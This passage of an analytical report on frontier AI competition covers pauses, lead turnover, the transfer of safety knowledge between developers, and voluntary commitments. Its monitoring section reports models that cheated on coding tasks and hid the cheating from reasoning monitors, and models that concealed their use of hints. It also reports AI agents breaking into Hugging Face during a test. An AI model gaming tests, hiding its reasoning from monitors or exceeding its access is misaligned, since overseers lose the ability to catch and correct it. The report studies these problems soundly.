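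This puts a time limit on an agreement to pause, because each side needs time to discover cheating and respond. With Gan's chosen values, both countries would find the agreement worthwhile until about month 19. If they also agreed to do the same amount of safety research and could verify this, the limit would move to about month 25.

Leading companies resemble each other more than the two countries in Gan's main example do. If the leader stopped, a follower that was six months behind, had the same computing power and learned nothing from the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. It would take less than six months because the follower would have more computing power than the leader had at the same stage. By the same formula, a company with a seven-week lead could stop for a little over six weeks before its rival caught up. Anthropic and OpenAI are less than seven weeks apart, so neither could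 stop for that long without falling behind.

The benefit of a long halt also depends on how the leader uses it. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% when both countries race. A 12-month halt by the leader alone reduces it to 29% if the leader moves its research computing power into safety work, but only to 71% if it gives all its computing power to customers. These figures rely on deliberately pessimistic inputs and assume that the danger ends when either country finishes developing very advanced AI. If the follower continues and remains dangerous, the risk is 94% even when the leader spends the halt on safety.

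### Six weeks or three days?

Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run was a small real test of this question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained that the run would start in January instead of November, at least six weeks late, so that the company could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

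The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect on the wider danger. Its model predicted a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run, while two to three days is the delay in reaching a level of capability. Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Chips set aside for the run can also be used for experiments or further training of existing models. Much recent progress has come from training after pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,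 listed advances outside pretraining as a difficulty for his own proposal to limit pretraining.

A much shorter delay can have a larger effect if it slows the use of AI in research. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effects accumulate because the wait applies to every new model, but they are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

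So the pretraining delay could hurt Anthropic's business a good deal while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. But its main purpose is to improve security and alignment. If the extra six weeks prevent someone from stealing the weights, or produce a better-aligned model, the delay will have done more good than postponing dangerous AI by two or three days.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. But if the delay was real, it shows that a developer can take at least a short precaution without a secure lead. A serious scare can evidently make a developer more careful, even if a secure lead might not. OpenAI had paused training in July after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing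 AI models, during a security test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Neither pause committed anyone to pause again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that earlier temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that all frontier developers needed to move at a predictable pace that outsiders could check.

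### Keeping a careful developer in front

Some people concerned about AI risk want safety-minded companies to stay at the frontier so that they have a lead to use when it matters most. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) defends a version of this as a backup in case governments fail to agree on a global pause. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the position Alexander opposes. In his plan, the leading safety-minded companies develop AI almost to the point of superintelligence, then pause together. They use their joint lead over less careful companies to do alignment research, and release their system just before those companies would overtake them. Alexander calls this "burning the lead".

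The plan requires a developer to be ahead at a critical moment, and nobody can choose when that moment comes. Between February 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic held first place on Epoch AI's index for 124 of 831 days, or about 15%. If the critical moment had come on a random day in that period, Anthropic would probably have been behind. A lead shared by two or three companies would last longer than one company's, but all of them would have to be careful and willing to stop together.

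The companies would also have to give up their advantage when it was worth the most, and investors and governments might want them to use it. A company that was committed to safety while it was catching up could have new managers or new obligations by the time it had a lead.

Even a company that kept its lead and its principles might not have enough time. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years. No lead since GPT-4's has lasted a year. Alexander replies that research done with extremely capable models could achieve more in a few months than earlier research could. That is possible, but the plan would then depend on help from systems whose alignment was still in doubt.

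Critics also object that the strategy speeds up the race. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) compares Alexander's plan with openly nationalistic calls for America to build powerful AI first. It argues that the two differ in tone, but that under both, people who consider themselves the good side should accelerate. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's efforts to build superintelligence encourage others to do the same. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, with μ at 2, enmity at 1 and public information, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%. That calculation assumes the newcomer is no more principled than the others, which Anthropic's supporters would dispute.

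Mowshowitz also notes that a company can promote good practice from second place. Amodei's account of recruitment supports this, because rivals notice why researchers choose a company even when it isn't first. This kind of influence requires a place in the leading group, which has been much easier to keep than first place, whereas a developer must be ahead to use up its lead on safety work. The case for staying near the front is therefore stronger than the case for racing to be first.

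### Would someone else take its place?

People who defend staying in the race often say that if one company stopped, another would replace it. Decker expects trailing companies to catch up and take more risks if the leaders paused. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Anthropic has said that a lasting pause would need the other leading developers to take part. This is a convenient argument for a company that wants to continue. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call to slow down was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

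The record supports part of the argument. Competitors matched OpenAI's first reasoning models within about six months, and no company has had a capability to itself for long. If Anthropic closed, some of its researchers would probably join competitors, and the owners of its rented data centres would look for new tenants, which would help other companies replace it.

If a leader that is six months ahead stops, the frontier is still delayed by at least six months, assuming that the follower does not speed up. The delay is longer if the follower has been learning from the leader. In Gan's example, the follower takes 12 months to cover ground that it would have covered in six if the leader had continued. "Simply replaced" is therefore accurate when two companies are level, but not when followers depend on copying the leader.

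A company could also pause without closing. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume the research if nobody follows. It would keep its researchers and income and lose only some of its competitive position.

A comment on StanislavKrym's post illustrates why this matters with numbers. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but 60% if a less careful company does so instead. To complete the example, suppose also that the chance is 95% if everyone pauses. An unconditional halt by Anthropic is then worthwhile only if it has at least a 57% chance of persuading the others to pause. If Anthropic would instead resume after an unsuccessful pause, and the lost ground would reduce the chance of a good outcome from 80% to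 78%, the pause needs only about a 12% chance of persuading them to be worthwhile.

These numbers are guesses, but the comparison shows that the replacement argument is much weaker against a temporary pause than against a permanent exit. Irving acknowledges that a company that paused temporarily would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

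### The case for turnover

If leads are short, it matters whether a change of leader is bad for safety. One argument for turnover is that it limits the power of any single company. A developer that stayed far ahead for years could decide who had access to the most capable systems and on what terms. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 includes spreading power across more companies and countries. Turnover alone would not spread power that widely, since the same three companies could trade first place indefinitely, but it would make it harder for one of them to make a temporary lead permanent.

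Having several developers near the top also protects customers when one developer fails them. While export controls made Claude Fable 5 unavailable in June 2026, OpenAI had a model that scored almost the same. But having several developers does not protect against accidents that affect everyone, and each additional developer is another that could cause one. If each developer independently had a 2% chance a year of causing such an accident, the yearly risk would be 2% with one developer and about 6% with three.

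Turnover could also let better safety practices replace worse ones. A new leader might bring stronger security, more open testing or a governance structure that its predecessor refused to adopt. In September, for instance, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Customers who value giving evaluators this access could favour a company that does so.

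At present, however, developers take first place by scoring higher on capability tests, and safety filters can lower their scores. A more careful company can win under those conditions, as Anthropic's success suggests, but so can a less careful one. Competitive pressure can also lead a careful company to weaken its promises if it has reserved the right to do so when a rival moves first. For turnover to improve safety regularly, customers, employees or governments would have to respond strongly enough to poor safety practices to make a developer lose its place.

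## How does safety knowledge pass from one developer to the next?

A developer that overtakes a rival can build on the rival's safety work only if it has access to that work, for example through published papers or by hiring the rival's researchers. Methods spread quickly in these ways, but practical skill spreads more slowly and is easier to lose. A safety team's power to delay a release doesn't spread at all, because each developer decides whether to grant it.

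### What there is to pass on

Safety knowledge takes several forms, and they travel differently.

- Published methods are open to anyone. In 2017 six researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could train an AI system by repeatedly choosing the better of two examples of its behaviour. All the leading developers went on to use versions of this technique.
- Software and tests include filters, monitoring programs and private sets of test questions. They belong to the company, so an employee who takes them to a competitor risks a lawsuit.
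- Written procedures include safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind the next May. A competitor can copy the text of a framework without hiring anyone who has used it.
- Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. An experienced tester may sense that a model's low score on a dangerous task reflects a badly designed test and not a harmless model.
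- Authority is a safety team's power to see unreleased models, obtain chips for its work and hold up a release.

The table shows what is likely to happen to each.

| | One person changes jobs | Spin-out | Acquisition | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Available to all | Available to all | Available to all | Available to all |
| Software and tests | Stay behind | Founders must rebuild them | Pass to the buyer | Sold or lost |
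| Written procedures | Stay behind, unless public | Founders rewrite them | Pass to the buyer, who can change them | Public ones survive |
| Tacit knowledge | Moves in part | Moves with the team | Passes only if staff stay | Scatters with the staff |
| Authority | Does not move | Founders can create it | Depends on the buyer | Ends |

### Car makers and their offspring

Spin-outs are best documented in the early American car industry. In *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, Klepper (2001) traced the origins of all 725 companies that entered the industry between 1895 and 1966. In 145 of them, at least one founder had previously worked for or founded another car maker.

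Klepper estimated how a company's background affected its yearly risk of leaving the industry. In simplified form,

risk of exit = e^(a × age) × e^(b × background),

where a depends on when the company entered and b measures the effect of its founders' experience. Spin-outs lasted longer if their parents had lasted a long time or had recently been the largest producer. They also did better if there was a clear reason for the split, which usually meant that the new firm was building on its parent's expertise. Once Klepper allowed for these factors, simply being a spin-out brought no significant advantage.

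Successful parent companies also had more spin-outs. Olds, Buick (later part of General Motors), Cadillac and Ford produced 22 between them, and those led to 19 more. Ten of the next twelve Detroit companies to become leading producers were among these descendants. Klepper concluded that key abilities belonged "as much in people as organizations".

The study cannot show exactly what the founders learned from their employers, since successful companies may simply have attracted more capable people. *Scaling Production*, a later paper on Detroit's rise, re-examines Klepper's explanation and notes that it relies mainly on how long firms survived. Survival is a particularly indirect measure for safety, because inheriting a habit of careful testing might not help a car maker last longer, as inheriting a better production method would.

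Klepper also found that people were more likely to leave and start a company around the time another firm bought their employer. A firm that buys a developer for its safety knowledge may therefore lose some of that knowledge because the purchase prompts employees to leave.

### Why a blueprint was not enough

If documents held all safety knowledge, a company could dismiss its experts and hire new ones later. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) investigated whether documents held all the knowledge needed to design nuclear weapons. They drew on the wartime history of the Los Alamos laboratory, interviews with nearly 50 current or retired weapons laboratory staff, and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries.

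Los Alamos began with most of the relevant physics already worked out. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes an initial plan for a laboratory of 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but tasks that had looked simple also proved very hard. The physicists had expected the military to supply a gun that could fire one piece of uranium into another, but they ended up designing most of it themselves.

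Other countries found that even a detailed description left much to learn. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description and diagram of the American bomb. The Soviet and British programmes started by trying to reproduce an American design, but MacKenzie and Spinardi judge that each came closer to reinventing the bomb than to copying it. They infer that if nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for about two generations, the know-how might disappear, and people would have to work much of it out again from the surviving documents.

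They call this evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive. A later team would know that a bomb was possible, and could learn some of the skills from civilian nuclear power. AI safety is also too young for its knowledge to have died out with a generation. The more immediate danger is that an experienced team breaks up before its members have trained anyone else.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

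A change of owner need not break up the staff. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies, which earned market prices for electricity instead of regulated ones. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the sold reactors with those that the utilities had kept:

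effect of sale = change at sold reactors − change at unsold reactors.

This comparison removes industry-wide trends. Hausman found fewer fires, unplanned changes in power and serious enforcement actions at the sold reactors, and lower radiation exposure for workers. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare, but she found no sign that safety had worsened. A separate study that she cites found that output also rose by about ten percentage points.

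Hausman's explanation is that an accident could close a plant for months and cost its new owner large profits. This incentive depends on a strong regulator that can shut unsafe plants. She warns that an owner expecting to close a plant soon might skip repairs, and that the records cannot directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

The improvement itself is in doubt. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns after correcting what it describes as problems with the data and methods. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out 2008 and 2009. The more cautious conclusion is that the sales did not make the plants noticeably less safe.

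Hausman's study and MacKenzie and Spinardi's concern different changes, so their results need not conflict. The reactors Hausman studied kept running under the same regulator, so people went on practising their skills and the rules stayed in force. A company that buys an AI developer can close its safety team and cancel its internal rules, and no regulator comparable to the nuclear one licenses each model. AI developers may be more like Klepper's car makers, whose employees could take the most valuable knowledge with them when they left.

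### What Anthropic took from OpenAI

Anthropic's founders brought their safety research with them from OpenAI. Two of the 2017 paper's six authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, were among those who left to found the company in 2021. By the end of that year, Anthropic had published its own work on training models with people's ratings. In 2022 it introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles.

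OpenAI kept the original technique. It hired Jan Leike, another of the six authors, from DeepMind in early 2021, and later used people's ratings to train ChatGPT. The method therefore continued at both companies, and competition led to two versions of it.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, suffered more from the split. Chris Olah had led this work at OpenAI and continued it at Anthropic. OpenAI published a major paper from the old team in March 2021, but its next prominent result came more than two years later. Anyone could still read the papers, but OpenAI had lost many of the people who knew how to take the work further.

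Klepper (2007), in *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital*, argues that disagreements within a company lead employees to found competitors. *When Do Spinouts Enhance Parent Firm Performance?* examined American car makers from 1890 to 1986 and found that parent companies did better after spin-outs that left them more coherent, for example by concentrating their resources on their main business. If the people who leave an AI developer are the ones who argued for caution, the company may become both better organised and less careful.

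### Where the Superalignment team went

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways for people to control AI far more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In one experiment, the team used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the training of GPT-4, much as people might one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, which was better than the model supervising it but below its own full capability.

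OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, resigned. Leike joined Anthropic to lead a new team on the same problems, including how to supervise strong models with weaker ones. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over its alignment work, moved to Anthropic that August and left six months later. Other team members stayed at OpenAI in different research groups.

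Much of the research continued at OpenAI. In June 2024 the company published the old team's method for finding 16 million patterns of activity inside GPT-4. Bowen Baker, who had worked on the GPT-2 experiment, later led research at the company on monitoring what models write as they reason. But OpenAI no longer had a single group with its own leaders, a long-term goal and a claim on computing power. Anthropic gained experienced people, but Leike's new job there gave him no say over OpenAI's releases.

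IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Financial Times report, reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in late July 2026. The team assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks. According to the summary, existing teams were to take over its work on subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. OpenAI disputed the report and insisted that the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

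Splitting up such a team could improve its work, because cybersecurity specialists would sit closer to the engineers who build the filters. But it could also leave nobody who sees all the risks or has enough standing to stop a release. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had come from Anthropic only in February, bringing his knowledge of its methods to OpenAI. Within six months he had a different job, and IT之家 reported that he would now study AI that improves itself.

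### What buyers and partners inherit

Google merged two of its own AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. This was a mild test of what survives a merger, because Google had owned DeepMind since 2014 and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, stayed on to lead the new organisation. DeepMind's alignment research continued. In 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI teams from another division into the merged organisation, which also published its first safety framework that year.

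Developers publish their research less openly than they once did. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some strategically important papers on generative AI by up to six months. Such delays need not affect safety research, which Google DeepMind has continued to publish. But developers often need to know how a model works before they can apply a safety method to it, so secrecy about capabilities can slow the spread of safety practices.

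xAI changed far more. All eleven people who founded it with Elon Musk in 2023 had reportedly left by the spring of 2026, shortly after SpaceX bought the company. One of them, Igor Babuschkin, left in 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, while another, Kyle Kosic, had gone to OpenAI. SpaceX got the models, the data centres and the written procedures, including a risk framework from August 2025, but not the founding team.

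The framework named tests for risks such as dishonesty and help with biological weapons, so a new employee could in principle repeat them. There is less evidence that the organisation behind it survived. In February 2026 a former employee told The Verge that safety at xAI was effectively dead. That person may have a grievance or have seen only part of the company, but every founder except one has left, so xAI has very likely lost some tacit knowledge.

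A large company can also hire a start-up's staff and license its technology without buying the start-up. In August 2024 Google did this with Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters. Google hired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and about 30 of Character.AI's roughly 130 employees. Character.AI kept its product and users but stopped focusing on training its own large models.

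The deal separated many of the people who knew the models best from the company responsible for its users. That October, the mother of a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. The remaining staff introduced a separate model for teenagers that December and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with the chatbots in November 2025. They could evidently develop new safeguards without the founders, but they did so after serious harm and under legal pressure. A deal of this kind does not ensure that a safety expert stays with the product.

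### Do job moves spread safety practice?

Shazeer and John Jumper both left Google for competitors in June 2026. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) describes Shazeer as a joint leader of Google's Gemini models and Jumper as a researcher on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither was mainly a safety researcher, so their moves show how easily skill can pass between developers but provide little evidence about whether safety practices pass with it.

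Lilian Weng's career is a more relevant example. She ran safety research at OpenAI until late 2024, then helped found Thinking Machines Lab. In the summer of 2026 she became the fourth co-founder to leave that company within a year. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* relayed a report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI that helps build better AI. She may bring a safety specialist's habits to one of the riskiest areas of research, but safety researchers who change jobs don't always continue doing safety work.

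Other people leave the field. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in the same week in February. Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, hoped to study poetry. A public resignation can warn outsiders about a problem, but it does not transfer the researcher's skills to another developer.

The pace of departures matters as much as their number. Suppose a team of ten loses a fifth of its remaining original members each year and replaces them. After three years, about five of the original ten remain (10 × 0.8³ ≈ 5), and newcomers have had plenty of time to learn from them. If eight leave in one month, the remaining two must train eight replacements while doing all the team's work. Axios similarly says that research depends on trust, shared experience and teams that stay together for a long time,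 and that frequent departures interrupt it.

Moves between the leading companies help most when people leave gradually and take up similar work elsewhere. A trailing developer could gain a great deal by hiring even one experienced tester. But a rich company can also hire away most of a small team at once. Legal disputes also limit what people can safely bring with them. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees, alleging that it extracted confidential information from people it wanted to hire.

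Safety researchers can share their practices without changing jobs, but this too depends on their employer's trust. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable.

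OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and denied that it had fired them for raising safety concerns. They disputed this in a joint letter. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, while Wang said her firing concerned access to an executive's email. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, working with other companies and outside evaluators requires sharing some technical detail, and employees may avoid such work if they cannot tell what will get them fired.

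### When the models outgrow the method

A safety technique can also become obsolete at a company that keeps all its staff and its lead. One technique at risk is reading how models reason, which Korbak and Balesni worked on before they joined OpenAI. In July 2025, when Korbak was at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni was at the research group Apollo Research, they led a paper by more than 40 researchers from across the field. It argued that developers should try to preserve this ability because it was useful but fragile.

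Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in ordinary language. The model produces each new word from the text so far, so writing out the steps helps it solve the problem. A second AI model can read these steps and alert people if the steps mention, for instance, a plan to cheat on a test. In March 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor of this kind caught 95% of the cheating they were looking for in a set of programming tasks, while a monitor that saw only the model's actions and answers caught 60%.

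The written steps can be misleading. Baker and colleagues also trained a model with penalties for writing about cheating. It often continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it, so the monitor missed more of the cheating. A month later, Anthropic researchers put hints in questions and checked whether models acknowledged using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer.

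A new design could remove the written reasoning steps entirely. In December 2024, researchers at Meta described a model that feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of turning them into words. These numbers can carry far more information than words. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), while a list of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold over 65,000 bits. A model that reasons in numbers could in principle consider several possible solutions at once, but a person or a monitor would have no written reasoning to read.

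This kind of change would improve a developer's ability to build models but destroy some of its ability to monitor them. Its engineers, chips and training data would still be useful, so it could easily keep its lead. But its monitors, its records of past misbehaviour and its staff's experience of reading suspicious reasoning would lose much of their value.

By September 2026, concern about such a loss extended to OpenAI's best models. That month, The Information published an article about a secret technique behind GPT-6 Astra, which returned OpenAI to first place on Epoch AI's index. Forlini reports that the three dismissed employees denied leaking concerns about the ability to monitor Astra, and that their letter urged OpenAI to preserve close monitoring of its advanced models. Such concern is weaker evidence than a measured decline. Repeating Baker's comparison on each new model, with and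 without access to its reasoning, would show how much a developer had lost.

Interpretability could replace part of what monitors now do, because it examines a model's internal activity directly. But it requires different tools and experience, and a developer would need both before relying on models whose reasoning nobody could read.

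## What becomes of voluntary commitments when a developer falls behind or changes hands?

A voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the company that made it chooses to keep it. Developers have missed or loosened commitments both while leading and while behind, and too few have fallen behind or changed owners to show whether either makes a company less likely to keep its commitments. The clearer risk is that a company that never made them takes the lead. Of ten companies that might one day overtake OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, seven have no known safety framework and six have signed none of the three main joint pledges.

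### What the companies promised

| Joint pledge | Date | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| | July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |
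| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |

In 2023 the companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-made sound and images. They also agreed to publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society and apply AI to major social problems. Apple joined ten months after the others, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

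The Seoul commitments went further. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next international summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Four more companies joined later.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks by the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs around the Paris deadline, and xAI followed in August 2025.

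President Trump, OpenAI's president, and the heads or founders of five companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. They agreed on "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the one-page text "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) said it made self-regulation Washington's answer to a series of AI safety failures.

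Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the Accord and circulated a draft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the companies agreed on the text, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. The Accord contained no penalties or dates.

The dates came in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) listed what each of the six companies had agreed to do.

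- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

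### How well have companies kept their word?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of compliance with the 2023 commitments. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 16 companies. They agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

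The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16, including Meta, scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so gets no credit, even though secrecy about security can be sensible. The scoring was more generous on labelling AI-generated audio and images, where fourteen companies got full marks, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Leaving out the four labelling indicators lowers Inflection's score from 37% to 27%, but OpenAI's only from 83% to 81%. The gap between the frontier developers and the rest is therefore probably wider than the published scores suggest.

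The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practice more broadly. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. This included survey answers from five companies. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Safety framework only |
|---|---|---|---|
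| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and in 2026 the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Some of the changes in grade may therefore reflect these additions. The order of the companies is more informative. The three that have led on capability also rank highest on safety, though none of them does well.

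Some lapses are missed deadlines. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework that applied only to unspecified future models, and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline in May, released Grok 4 in July, and published the final framework six weeks later.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. Google said the March release was experimental, but anyone could use it. Sixty British politicians later signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place on Epoch AI's index for 22 days, so its lead had ended, or nearly ended, before outsiders could read about the model's safety.

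OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never delivered it and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

### Promises that depend on who is ahead

Several commitments apply differently to a leader and a follower. In July 2023 the White House limited its commitments to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". Read literally, this wording released any company that fell behind. It would not have covered Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, which was far behind the leader at release. The White House fixed this in September 2023 by covering any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, as Wang and colleagues explain.

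OpenAI made a much more ambitious promise of this kind in its charter of April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

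OpenAI has announced no agreement to assist a competitor, and it still competes with Anthropic for customers, researchers and the lead. That is not clearly a breach, since the two companies are level and OpenAI's promise to assist a rival applies only if the rival is about to build AGI first. But OpenAI also decides whether a rival is careful enough, how close it is and what assistance would involve, and a company that believes in its own approach will rarely conclude that a competitor is both safer and about to win.

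Keeping the promise would also cost far more now. OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders in 2018, but in September 2026 it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. Those investors would be putting money into a company that intends to compete.

Other clauses let a company relax its safeguards in response to a rival's actions. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than the rival.

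Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's commitment, published the same month, also depended in effect on other developers. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but a follower's model rarely enables anything that the leader's model does not. The promise therefore constrained Meta, which was not in the lead, less than it would have constrained a leading developer.

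There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a dangerous capability is already available to everyone, a second company that withholds it loses business and prevents little harm. The difficulty is that the least careful developer can then loosen everybody's obligations. Suppose a company has five rivals, and each independently has a 5% chance a year of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is

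1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Every new company at the frontier adds to that figure. The clauses could also set off a chain in which one company's adjustment gives the next a reason to adjust. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the rival, which limits this effect but depends on OpenAI's own assessment of both companies' safeguards.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

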